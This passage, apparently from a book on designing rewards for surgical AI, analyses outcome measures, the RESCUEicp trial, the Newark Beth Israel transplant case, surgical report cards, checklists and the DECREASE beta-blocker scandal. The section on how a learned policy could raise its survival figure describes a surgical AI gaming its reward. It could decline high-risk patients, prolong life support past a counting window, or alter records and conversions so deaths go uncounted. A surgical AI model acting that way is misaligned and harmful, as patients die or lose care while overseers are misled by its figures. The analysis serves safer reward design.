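Experts' ratings of skill may not be a better guide. In *Computer vision for evaluating retraction of the neurovascular bundle during nerve-sparing prostatectomy*, 32 men who recovered function and 32 who did not had similar average scores for how well the surgeon handled and held back tissue. With only 64 patients, the study could have missed a real difference, but the result is a reason to check experts' ratings against later function before training a program on them.

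Labelling every movement by hand limits how many operations researchers can study. Hung (2025) describes Frame-to-Outcome, a system that automatically recognises gestures in nerve-sparing videos, which typically contain about 270 gestures in ten minutes. According to HospiMedica's *AI Analyzes Surgical Movements to Improve Prostatectomy Outcomes*, the researchers tested it on 29 further operations and want to identify better techniques as well as predict recovery. Automatic labelling could let researchers study the thousands of operations needed to compare the same gesture in similar anatomy.

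### Rewards for robots in simulation

Simulators avoid most of these difficulties because they can measure progress at every moment. Shahid and colleagues found simulation studies of surgical tasks such as cutting, holding tissue aside, suctioning blood and steering a guidewire through a vessel. When a robot learns to pull tissue towards a target, the designers can give it points for finishing, small rewards for reducing the distance and a penalty for pulling too hard. The outcome rewarded here is only one step in the process of treating a patient, so somebody must already have chosen the right step.

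If a robot gets a point for every second that the tissue is within a centimetre of the target, it can score more by hovering there than by finishing. If it is instead rewarded for the change in a potential equal to minus the distance, hovering adds no reward when the discount factor γ is 1.

A program can also offset penalties with rewards. If finishing earns 10 points and each excessive pull loses 1, a robot that pulls too hard nine times still ends with a positive score. *Constrained* reinforcement learning instead maximises the reward while keeping the expected number of excessive pulls below a fixed limit, however large the reward for finishing. Shahid and colleagues found explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulations in fewer than 3 percent of the applied studies. They also identified gaming of the reward as a persistent weakness of these systems.

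Success in a simulator also transfers unevenly to physical equipment. In the seven studies that tested the same task in both settings, success rates on physical equipment ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. Where the studies reported mean position errors, these differed by no more than 0.61 mm between settings, so accurate positioning seems to transfer better than success at the whole task. A simulator can also penalise only the damage it models, so a robot that trains on tissue that never tears will not learn how hard it can safely pull on a real gallbladder.

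## When survival figures improve and patients do not benefit

A hospital's survival rate can rise while its patients are no better off. The extra survivors may be in a condition many of them would have refused to live in. The hospital may also raise its rate without improving anyone's care, for example by turning away the sickest patients. Measuring recovery as well as survival would reveal the survivors' poor condition, but a hospital that turned away the sickest patients would still look good on both measures.

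### Skull surgery after a brain injury

After a severe head injury, the brain can swell inside the skull until the pressure restricts its blood supply. In a decompressive craniectomy, surgeons remove a large piece of skull to give the brain room. The RESCUEicp trial tested this operation as a last resort. Between 2004 and 2014, investigators in 20 countries randomly assigned 408 patients to have the operation or to continue with medical treatment. In every patient, the pressure inside the skull had stayed above 25 mm Hg for at least an hour despite earlier treatment. Assessors who did not know each patient's assigned treatment then rated the outcome on a scale from death to full recovery.

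| State after six months | Surgery (201 patients) | Medical treatment (188 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 26.9% | 48.9% |
| Vegetative state | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Dependent on others for care | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| Independent at home only | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| Independent outside the home, with some disability | 23.4% | 19.7% |
| Good recovery | 4.0% | 6.9% |

For every 100 patients assigned to surgery, 22 more were alive at six months. The investigators estimated that six of those 22 were in a vegetative state, eight depended on others for care and eight were independent at least at home.

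A program trained on these results would rank the two treatments differently depending on its reward. The next table gives each treatment's expected reward if the program receives 1 for the result in the left column and 0 for anything worse.

| Result rewarded at six months | Surgery | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 0.731 | 0.511 |
| Independent at least at home | 0.428 | 0.346 |
| Independent outside the home | 0.274 | 0.266 |
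| Good recovery | 0.040 | 0.069 |

A survival reward strongly favors the operation. A reward for living independently outside the home rates the two treatments about equally, and a reward for good recovery favors the other treatment. Only the survival difference is clear. The gap in independence at home could be due to chance (P = 0.12), and the comparison of good recovery depends on eight patients in one group and 13 in the other.

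All four rewards treat a vegetative state as no worse than death. A different reward could score independence at home or better as 1, death as 0, and a vegetative state or dependence on others for care as −w. The expected reward would be 0.428 − 0.303w for surgery and 0.346 − 0.165w for medical treatment, so medical treatment would rank higher when w exceeds about 0.6. With the twelve-month results, w would have to exceed 1.5 for medical treatment to rank higher, because more of the surgical patients were independent by then.

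According to *Evaluation of Outcomes Among Patients With Traumatic Intracranial Hypertension* (2022), 30 percent of the surgical group improved by at least one grade between six and 24 months, compared with 14 percent of the medical group. At 24 months, the surgical group had 21 more survivors per 100 patients. Of these additional survivors, four were in a vegetative state, two depended on others for care, and 15 were independent at least at home. A reward measured at six months would therefore have undervalued the operation for many patients. The trial may also understate the operation's effects, both good and bad, because 37 percent of the medical group eventually had the surgery.

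*The Current Status of Decompressive Craniectomy in Traumatic Brain Injury* describes the earlier DECRA trial, which randomly assigned 155 patients with more moderate pressure to early craniectomy or continued medical care. Death rates were almost equal (19 percent with surgery and 18 percent without), but 70 percent of the surgical group had an unfavourable outcome, against 51 percent of the others. This difference was no longer significant after the investigators adjusted for whether patients' pupils reacted to light, so more of the surgical patients may have been badly injured to begin with. *Decompressive craniectomy in traumatic brain injury*, a study of 299 Swedish patients, still describes the trial evidence as mixed and reports that the four centres differed in when and why they operated.

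### What patients say they would accept

Patients' preferences should determine how large w is. *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) reports the preferences of 226 people aged 60 or older with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. Nearly all (98.7 percent) would accept an easily tolerated treatment that restored their current health if the alternative was death. But 74.4 percent of these people would refuse it if it left them with severe functional impairment, and 88.8 percent would refuse it if it left them with cognitive impairment. A survival reward would count both outcomes as full successes, although most of these people said they would rather die.

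HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that, of 180 seriously ill inpatients surveyed in Pennsylvania, 68.9 percent rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death. 67.2 percent said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9 percent of needing care around the clock. But more than 70 percent rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death.

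One of the researchers, writing in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, warns against taking such ratings literally. Asking only about incontinence makes people focus on it and overlook the rest of their lives. Most respondents were also rating states they were not in, and people are poor at predicting how they would feel. Survivors often adapt. *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable outcome* notes that many disabled survivors of similar skull surgery after a stroke said they did not regret it, although some studies found this less often, especially among older people. It also questions whether a patient's later approval can justify an operation they might have refused. Survivors in a vegetative state cannot be interviewed, so such interviews leave out the worst outcomes.

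Preferences also vary too much for one reward to suit everyone. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, analysed the answers of 5,373 older Americans about two situations near the end of life: being unable to speak, walk or recognise others, and being in constant severe pain. In both, 69 percent would refuse all life-prolonging treatment. But about 15 percent would accept it in the first situation, and a program built on the assumption that everyone prefers death to severe disability would wrong them. In *Measuring patients’ medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, 23.4 percent of patients wanted care aimed at the longest possible life despite a higher risk of major health problems. The rest preferred care that was more likely to shorten their lives but would cause no such problems.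 *Admission to intensive care*, a review of decisions about very old patients, argues that such differences justify treating people with the same prognosis differently.

A program could not infer these preferences from treatment records. Skolarus and colleagues found no association between what people said they wanted and how many life-prolonging treatments they later received. They suggest that preferences may have changed or may have had little opportunity to influence care. Either way, someone would have to ask patients before surgery and give the program their answers.

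### Days alive and at home

A widely used compromise is to count the days a patient spends alive and at home after an operation. In the simplest version, researchers follow patients for 30 or 90 days and subtract the days spent in hospital, including any readmission. A more complete version also subtracts days in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres. A patient who leaves hospital after ten days and stays at home scores 80 out of 90.

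The number of days a patient spends at home after surgery has two advantages over survival as a measure. It reflects complications and slow recoveries, and it differs for almost every patient, while survival is recorded as 1 for everyone who lives. Ribeiro, Malhotra and colleagues (2024), in *Days at home after surgery as a perioperative outcome*, reviewed 78 studies that used it. One of them, with 1.1 million Swedish patients, found it statistically more efficient than counting deaths or complications. Hospitals can calculate it from records they already keep.

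The studies differ, however, in how they score deaths. Of the 78 studies, 28 treated the days after a death like days in hospital, 16 gave any patient who died a score of zero, and 18 did not report their method. Most of the others stopped counting at death. Four hypothetical patients, followed for 90 days, show the difference between the two most common rules.

| Patient | Days after death count as days in hospital | Any death scores zero |
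|---|---|---|
| Goes home on day 10 and dies there on day 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Goes home on day 40 and stays there | 50 | 50 |
| Moves to a nursing home on day 20 and stays there | 0 | 0 |
| Dies on day 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule gives a patient who died on day 60 the same score as one who recovered. The second gives death a lower score, but it gives no credit for time at home beforehand. An operation that gave someone with advanced cancer ten weeks at home, as intended, would still score zero if the patient died on day 85. *Effect of high-flow nasal therapy on patient-centred outcomes*, the protocol for a trial of oxygen treatment after heart surgery, uses the second rule.

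Designers also have to decide what counts as home. The nursing-home patient in the table scores zero, the same as someone who died on day 2, but would score 70 if only hospital days were subtracted. *High-Flow Nasal Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Surgery* used a stricter test, in which a day counts only if the patient is back in their usual residence without more support than before surgery. Under this test, a person who now needs constant care from relatives is not treated as recovered. But a day at home with a little extra help with shopping also scores zero, the same as a day on a ventilator.

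Even a score of zero for death may be too high. Suppose one treatment has a 2 percent death rate and its survivors spend an average of 80 days at home, while another has a 4 percent death rate and its survivors average 83 days. The average scores are 0.98 × 80 = 78.4 and 0.96 × 83 = 79.7. A program rewarded with this measure would choose the second treatment, accepting twice as many deaths for an average of three more days at home per survivor. To reverse the order, a death would have to score below −64. Any composite measure determines how much lesser harm counts as equal to a death, whether or not its designers chose that amount deliberately.

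### Newark Beth Israel

In 2019, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published recordings of staff meetings at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center, a New Jersey hospital whose transplant programme depended on its survival rate. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the two public insurance schemes, judged transplant programmes by the share of patients alive one year after surgery. If too few survived, CMS could audit a programme and withdraw its Medicare funding. More than 20 programmes had lost that funding in the previous decade, and most of them closed.

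Newark Beth Israel transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the patients died within a year. Its one-year survival rate was 84.2 percent, compared with 91.5 percent nationally. A seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6 percent. With so few operations, much of the shortfall could have been bad luck. If every patient had the national average risk, a programme of this size would have six or more deaths about one year in ten, and seven or more about one year in 26.

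Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran, was the patient who might have been the seventh. He suffered brain damage during his transplant in September 2018 and never woke up. At a meeting in April 2019, the programme's director said that the team had to keep him alive at least until June 30, the date of the next national report on transplant survival. He advised staff not to offer the family a change to palliative care, which aims at comfort, until September, a year after the operation. He called this "very unethical" on the recording. Young's sister, who made decisions on his behalf, said that nobody discussed his future care with her until late July, and that even then nobody explained his prognosis or her options in any detail.

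ProPublica concluded that the team appeared to have tailored medical decisions for at least four patients to the survival rate. Three people familiar with one man's case said he was well enough to go home in May 2019, but according to his medical record, he would stay until May 27 "to hit his one year anniversary". He told ProPublica he had wanted to spend the holiday weekend with his family. In one recording, a surgeon recalled a lung transplant patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, went to a rehabilitation centre and died the same day.

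At another meeting, the director argued that the team would save nobody if the programme closed. Klugman replies in *When Patients Are Maintained to Improve Hospital Stats* that keeping a poorly performing programme open benefits only the hospital. That claim is too strong, because patients might have had to wait longer or travel further for a heart if the programme had closed. But the survival rate was supposed to help regulators decide whether the programme should stay open, and the team was trying to influence that rate. The director's argument also does not justify keeping information from a patient's family.

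The hospital said it was reviewing the programme and its leadership. It said excerpts from long, complex medical discussions could distort their intent when taken out of context, and that the programme had consistently met or exceeded regulatory requirements. It did not answer questions about Young, although his family had given permission.

Chen (2019) reported in *Feds to Investigate Hospital Alleged to Have Kept Vegetative Patient Alive* that CMS would investigate. The agency found that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious category of violation, and required corrective plans. ProPublica later reported that the hospital had carried out the plans but disputed some of the findings, saying that the inspectors lacked the evidence and expertise to judge patients' outcomes. Young died in September 2022, four years after the transplant, so the official figures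 accurately counted him as a one-year survivor. His sister has sued the hospital and members of his medical team for malpractice, alleging that severely low blood pressure during the operation caused his brain damage, and that a month before it the hospital had failed to act on its own staff's advice to measure blood pressure more often.

CMS also stopped requiring transplant programmes to submit outcome data to keep their Medicare funding. The agency had finalised the rule as part of a wider deregulation before ProPublica published its story, so the change was not a response to the case. It weakened the financial incentive to game the survival figure, but it also weakened a means of detecting poor programmes. The national registry continued to publish one-year survival rates, so hospitals still had reputations to protect.

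### Surgical report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

Keeping patients alive until a deadline takes months of effort, whereas a surgeon can turn down a high-risk patient in a single consultation. ProPublica and Klugman both describe pressure on transplant centres to turn such patients down. The longest debate about this practice concerns coronary bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons in the early 1990s.

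*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) found that risk-adjusted mortality fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Better surgery could explain the fall, but so could a change in which patients had surgery, if risk adjustment failed to capture how sick they were.

For *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996), Schneider and Epstein surveyed heart surgeons and cardiologists in Pennsylvania. Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 percent of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. In the same year, Omoigui, Miller and colleagues reported in *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery* that the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio was receiving more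 patients from New York than before, and that these patients were at higher risk than the clinic's other patients.

But one hospital's referrals may not represent a whole state. In *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found in Medicare records that the share of older New Yorkers who left the state for a bypass fell from 12.5 percent in 1987 to 11.3 percent in 1992. Older patients in New York also became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack, and deaths after bypass surgery fell faster there than in the country as a whole. This is good evidence that surgeons did not cut back on bypasses in general, but they could have performed more operations overall while still avoiding the sickest patients.

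*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) addressed this possibility by also following older heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. If a surgeon declines to operate and the patient dies, the death is missing from the surgical figures but still appears in a count of everyone who had a heart attack. Compared with other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier after report cards were introduced, while sicker heart attack patients had worse outcomes. The study covered only the first years of the report cards, and it also found a benefit, better matching between patients and hospitals. It is still the most convincing evidence on selection because its design would have detected harm to patients who never reached an operating room.

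### How a learned policy could raise its survival figure

A surgical program could learn to raise its survival figure without benefiting patients, even though it has no reputation to protect. Some of the policies it could learn in training resemble what surgeons and hospitals have done. The methods below are inferences from those human cases and from arithmetic, not observations of a surgical program.

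| Route | What the program has to influence |
|---|---|
| Choosing easier patients | Who has surgery |
| Moving deaths past the window | Care after the operation |
| Dropping cases from the count | Records, or which category an operation falls into |

A program that advises whether to operate could *choose easier patients* without any access to records. Suppose it receives 1 if a patient survives surgery, −9 if the patient dies and 0 if nobody operates. For a patient with a survival probability of p, the expected reward for operating is

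p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only when p is above 0.9. A patient with a perforated bowel might have a 60 percent chance of survival with surgery and 20 percent without it. Operating would have an expected reward of −3 and declining would have 0, so the program would advise against the operation that triples the patient's chance of living.

Scoring every patient considered for surgery, whether or not they have it, removes this incentive. Operating would still score −3, but declining would now score 10 × 0.2 − 9 = −7. Dranove and colleagues applied the same remedy to the report cards. This approach requires the hospital to follow the patients it turns away, as the NoLap study did.

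A program that only estimates risk could have a similar effect if it overstated the danger for frail patients, because surgeons would decline to operate on more of them. A robot that only moves instruments could not affect survival figures this way, since someone else has already chosen the patient. But if it can ask the surgeon to take over, it could raise its survival rate by handing back the difficult operations, as long as its figures leave those out.

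A surgical AI can *move deaths past the window* without any control over admissions or records. In another invented example, 100 patients have a leak where their bowel was surgically joined. With one treatment, 80 recover and 20 die within 30 days. With another, 75 recover and the other 25 are kept alive on machines past day 30 but die before day 90.

| Survivors counted | First treatment | Second treatment |
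|---|---|---|
| At 30 days | 80 | 100 |
| At 90 days | 80 | 75 |

A program rewarded for 30-day survival would learn to choose the second treatment, although it leads to five more deaths. It could learn this without representing the deadline, because prolonged life support would bring a higher reward. If its state included the number of days since surgery, it could also learn to reduce support after day 30, when a death no longer lowers the reward. Only a program that influences treatment on the ward or in intensive care could do much of this. If the reward were based on in-hospital mortality, advice about when to transfer patients to a nursing home would have the same effect.

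Extending the window makes this harder but does not prevent it, as the one-year count at Newark shows. Counting days at home would remove most of the reward for keeping someone on a ventilator, because days on the ventilator would score zero. A program rewarded that way could instead send patients home too early, although readmissions would reduce the gain.

*Dropping cases from the count* usually requires influence over records. A program that drafts operation notes or suggests diagnoses could affect whether a case meets the definition of the operation being counted. It could also add diagnoses that make patients look sicker than they are. A hospital with 20 deaths and 20 expected deaths has a ratio of 1.0. If added diagnoses raise the expected number to 25, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the hospital appears better than average with the same 20 deaths. Klugman describes hospitals that already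 manipulate these records, assigning patients a different main diagnosis to obtain higher payments.

Some cases can drop out of the survival figures without any change to a record. Suppose the reward covers only gallbladder operations that surgeons complete laparoscopically. If the program advises converting to open surgery whenever a patient starts to do badly, any death that follows is not counted. Every conversion might be medically defensible, which would make the pattern hard to detect. Designers can also exclude deaths before training begins, as the Florida study did with those in the first 24 hours, and the program is then not trained to avoid them.

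## What clinical rules and protocols are for

Surgeons have always had to learn from results that are rare, late and affected by chance, so they rely partly on *protocols*, which are written clinical rules for what to do in defined situations. A surgeon can follow a protocol without having seen what happens to patients when someone breaks it. Designers of a surgical AI can use protocols as process rewards or as limits on what the AI may do, but they first need to know what each rule requires and how good the evidence for it is.

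### Four kinds of rule

Rules differ in what they demand and in how much they leave to the person who applies them.

| Kind | Example | What it demands | Judgement it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Before the first cut, the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics needed | Fixed steps at fixed moments | Little about whether to take the step, more about what to do if the answer is no |
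| Stop rule | Cut nothing until the critical view of safety is clear | Waiting until a condition is met | Whether the condition is met, and what to do if it cannot be |
| Physiological threshold | Keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above | A response when a measurement crosses a line | Which response, such as fluid, a drug or a search for bleeding |
| Treatment guideline | Consider a certain drug before surgery for patients with heart disease | A preferred treatment for a group of patients | Whether this patient belongs to the group or is an exception |

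Designers can build stop rules, thresholds and guidelines into a program in different ways. A stop rule removes an action from the policy's options. For example, the program cannot clip the duct until the view is clear, however high the estimated value of clipping it. Designers often turn a threshold into a penalty, as in the Florida study of blood pressure, so the program can still cross the threshold if it gains enough elsewhere. They could make a guideline the default action and require strong evidence before the program departs from it.

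Thresholds are the clinical rules that are easiest to program and to take too literally. A rule that mean arterial pressure must be at least 65 mmHg is broken at 64 but not at 66, even though patients at those two pressures are in almost the same condition.

All four kinds can store evidence from far more patients than one surgeon will treat. They also give feedback on every operation, because the surgeon knows the same day whether the team followed the rule. And they let several people work together without negotiating each step.

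The World Health Organization's surgical checklist shows how a rule coordinates a team. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of it in eight hospitals. If the patient may lose 500 ml of blood or more, the team confirms before the anaesthetic that suitable intravenous lines and fluids are available. The surgeon later tells everyone how much bleeding to expect and which steps are unusual. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete. Each person can then rely on what the others have done. A program that made better decisions than the surgeon, but at moments nobody else expected, could lose some of this benefit.

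### The critical view of safety

Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct. A short side branch, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to this duct. Below the junction, the duct continues to the intestine as the common bile duct. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave the common hepatic and common bile ducts intact.

According to *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*, most bile duct injuries happen because the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and divides it. Inflammation or ordinary anatomy can make the ducts hard to tell apart. *A bifid gallbladder?* describes how a pouch at the neck of the gallbladder sometimes lies beneath the common hepatic duct, which can then look like the cystic duct. A patient with a bile duct injury may need several further procedures, including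 a complex reconstruction of the ducts, and may have repeated infections and a shorter life.

Strasberg and colleagues introduced the critical view to prevent this mistake. Before clipping or cutting either structure, the surgeon must

- clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the main duct
- separate the lowest third of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the surface behind it is visible
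- see two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder.

The surgeon uses the view to identify the cystic duct by its course rather than its appearance. A tube that continues past the gallbladder towards the liver cannot be the cystic duct, and the surgeon can only rule out such a course after clearing the tissue that hides it. A third structure entering the gallbladder means the surgeon has not yet understood the anatomy. The rule does not require exposing the common bile duct, which would carry its own risk of injury.

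Suppose the risk of bile duct injury is 0.4 percent when surgeons obtain this view and 1 percent when they skip it. These figures are illustrative, but both fall within the range of 0.1 to 1.5 percent that *A bifid gallbladder?* gives for laparoscopic surgery. The probability that a surgeon who skips the view 100 times sees no injury at all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Injuries in 100 operations | Surgeon who obtains the view | Surgeon who skips it |
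|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 37% |
| One | 27% | 37% |
| Two | 5% | 18% |
| Three or more | 1% | 8% |

If two such surgeons compare their records, there is about an even chance that the one who skips the view has had no more injuries than the other. A surgeon who has skipped it 100 times without trouble may conclude in good faith that it is unnecessary. Yet if 1,000 surgeons each skipped it 100 times, they would cause about 600 extra injuries among their 100,000 patients, and about 370 of the surgeons would have had no injuries at all.

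A study would need about 3,000 operations with the view and 3,000 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would need 60 years to perform that many, so personal results cannot replace the rule.

A program that learns from many hospitals could reach 6,000 operations quickly, so it depends on rules as a store of evidence less than a surgeon does. But the operations in which surgeons fail to obtain the view are often difficult ones, where injuries are more likely anyway, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the view's benefit. A program rewarded for 90-day survival would also learn little about these injuries, since most patients survive them.

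Checking whether the surgeon obtained the critical view of safety gives much more frequent feedback than waiting for injuries. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* reports that surgeons cannot obtain the view in around 10 percent of operations. At that rate, learning whether the surgeon obtained it provides 0.47 bits of information per operation, compared with 0.04 bits for learning whether an injury occurred at a risk of 0.4 percent. The extra information is useful only if obtaining the view prevents injuries.

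The argument that confirming the cystic duct's identity before cutting prevents bile duct injuries comes mainly from studies of how injuries happen, not from randomised trials. A trial would have to ask surgeons to omit this step in about 3,000 patients, even though almost all the international societies endorse it. Reasoning from mechanisms failed badly in CAST, where suppressing extra heartbeats did not save lives. The link is much more direct here, because a surgeon who has correctly identified the cystic duct is unlikely to cut the common bile duct by mistake. It is more certain that the step reduces injuries than by how much.

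The rule also has to cover cases where its condition cannot be met. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* that surgeons should recognise these cases and know other ways to finish the operation safely.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The WHO checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes and colleagues measured complications and deaths at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after introducing the checklist. Both fell by more than a third. Many health authorities adopted the checklist soon afterwards.

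From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the province's health records to compare surgery in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with surgery in the three months after.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
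|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Haynes and colleagues counted deaths and complications that occurred in hospital within 30 days of surgery, while Urbach and colleagues also counted deaths at home. The fall in deaths was statistically significant in the eight hospitals Haynes studied but not in Urbach's Ontario study. Neither study had a control group, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the results.

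Results from individual hospitals help explain how a checklist might work. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. The checklist very probably accounts for much of that improvement. At one of the richer hospitals, staff were already carrying out all six measured safety steps in 94 percent of operations, and that figure did not change. Complications there still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent.

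Something other than those six steps must explain the improvement at the richer hospital. One possibility is better communication, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study. Another is the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people work more carefully because they know somebody is studying them. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, which counts against the idea that the observer's presence alone caused the improvement, but the staff still knew their hospital was taking part.

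Even the original study gave only weak evidence that the checklist saves lives in wealthy countries. The death rate at the four richer hospitals fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could easily have been chance (P = 0.18).

The simplest explanation for Ontario's results is that many teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial in which Lucian Leape argues that true use was "undoubtedly much lower", because whoever fills in the form makes sure every box is ticked. Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist and co-wrote the eight-hospital study, makes the same point about Britain. He says in *When checklists work and when they don’t* that almost all hospitals there reported adopting it, but observers found that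 teams followed its critical elements in only 9 percent of cases. A program rewarded for completed checklists in the hospital's files would likewise learn to fill in the checklists, whether or not teams did the checks.

Gawande also thinks the Ontario study was too small to detect the benefit. Many of the operations carried almost no risk of death, and a fifth were on the eye. Urbach and colleagues had argued in their paper that more than 200,000 operations were enough. Both are partly right. The 95 percent interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, which rules out anything like the halving seen in the eight hospitals. But detecting the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points would take nearly 300,000 operations in each period. If that fall was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

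Comparing patients by whether their team completed the checklist does not show whether the checklist prevents deaths. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed it in 39 percent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death fell only for those patients, and rose by 57 percent for patients with no checklist at all. Leaving the form blank is unlikely to have caused any deaths. A team rushing to stop a haemorrhage has less time to fill it in, and its patient is already more likely to die.

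Several of these researchers returned to the argument in 2019 in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Urbach and Dimick object that the only published randomised trial took place in just two hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths. It did find fewer complications, but staff knew who was getting the checklist, and the analysis left out patients whose teams had not complied. Haynes and Gawande point to Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 39 percent during a long, well-supported safety programme, with no such change among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 percent at hospitals that completed a similar programme, but not at the others.

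Hospitals that complete a demanding programme might have improved without it. Haynes and Gawande accept this criticism, but reply that motivated teams still need a tool. The Scottish result is harder to dismiss, although the checklist's effect cannot be separated from that of the rest of the programme. The checklist probably reduces complications where it changes what teams do, but the original halving of deaths is a poor guide to what a well-run hospital should expect. Even Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using the checklist, because of its effects on teamwork.

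### A guideline based on unreliable trials

The checklist may have helped less than its supporters hoped, but there is little reason to think it killed patients, whereas a European guideline on beta-blockers may well have done so.

In 2009, the European Society of Cardiology published *Guidelines for pre-operative cardiac risk assessment and perioperative cardiac management*, by Poldermans, Bax and colleagues. The guideline gave its strongest recommendation, Class I, to starting a beta-blocker before high-risk surgery, and before other surgery in patients with known coronary disease or signs of poor blood flow to the heart. The year before, the POISE trial had reported more deaths among patients given a beta-blocker.

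Supporters of the drugs replied that POISE's investigators had started the drug only hours before surgery, while the DECREASE trials had reported good results from starting it earlier. *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery* describes DECREASE I, in which 112 patients about to have major surgery on their blood vessels received either standard care or standard care plus bisoprolol, beginning at least a week before the operation. Of those on bisoprolol, 3.4 percent died of cardiac causes or had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 34 percent of the others. This tenfold difference is based on only about 20 patients who had one of these events.

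Don Poldermans led the DECREASE trials and chaired the task force that wrote the European guideline. His university in Rotterdam later investigated the trials. In *β-blockade to prevent perioperative death in non-cardiac surgery*, Vaishnava and Eagle report that every DECREASE study the investigators examined had serious flaws, including invented methods, fabricated data and no evidence of patients' written consent. The investigators did not examine DECREASE I because it was too old for their remit. Nobody has shown that its data were false, but a small trial from the same group with such an extreme result is not a sound basis for a guideline.

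Bouri and colleagues then pooled the nine remaining trials, with 10,529 patients. Starting a beta-blocker before surgery raised the risk of death by 27 percent (95 percent interval 1 to 60 percent). POISE supplied most of those patients, so the pooled result does not independently confirm POISE. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014) found that the risk of death from heart disease was 83 percent lower with the drug in the DECREASE trials and 25 percent higher in the others, though the second figure could be due to chance. The contrast remained when the reviewers left out POISE. They also concluded that without DECREASE, there was too little evidence to judge the effect of starting the drug two or more days before surgery, which means the answer to POISE had depended on trials that were now in doubt.

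Critics estimated that the guideline might have caused 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. *Beta-blocking agents in cardiovascular disease; are they here to stay?* argues that the true number is probably much smaller, because nobody knows how many doctors followed the recommendation. This objection to the estimate is fair, but it doesn't defend the guideline, because it relies on doctors not having followed it.

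In 2013, the European and American cardiology societies issued a joint statement, which now accompanies the 2009 *Guidelines*. It advised doctors not to start beta-blockers routinely and to decide "on a case-by-case basis". Both societies published new guidelines in 2014. According to *Effect of Perioperative β-Blockers on Pulmonary Complications*, the American version recommends that patients already taking a beta-blocker continue, that doctors may consider starting one in patients at higher cardiac risk, and that nobody start one on the day of surgery. The European version also reduced starting the drug from a firm recommendation to an option. Under both new guidelines, doctors mostly decide for themselves whether to start the drug, a decision the earlier rules had largely settled.

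The question remains open for some patients. *Beta-Blocker Use in Patients Undergoing Non-Cardiac Surgery*, a more recent meta-analysis, found fewer deaths overall with the drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit was clearer in people with a history of heart failure. The paper urges caution because the studies it combined differed so much.

Five years passed between the European guideline and its replacement. A program trained to copy doctors during that time could have kept starting patients on beta-blockers after the guideline changed. If its designers had written the recommendation as a separate rule, with a list of the trials that supported it, they could have withdrawn the rule as soon as those trials came into question.

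## When experts deviate from the rules

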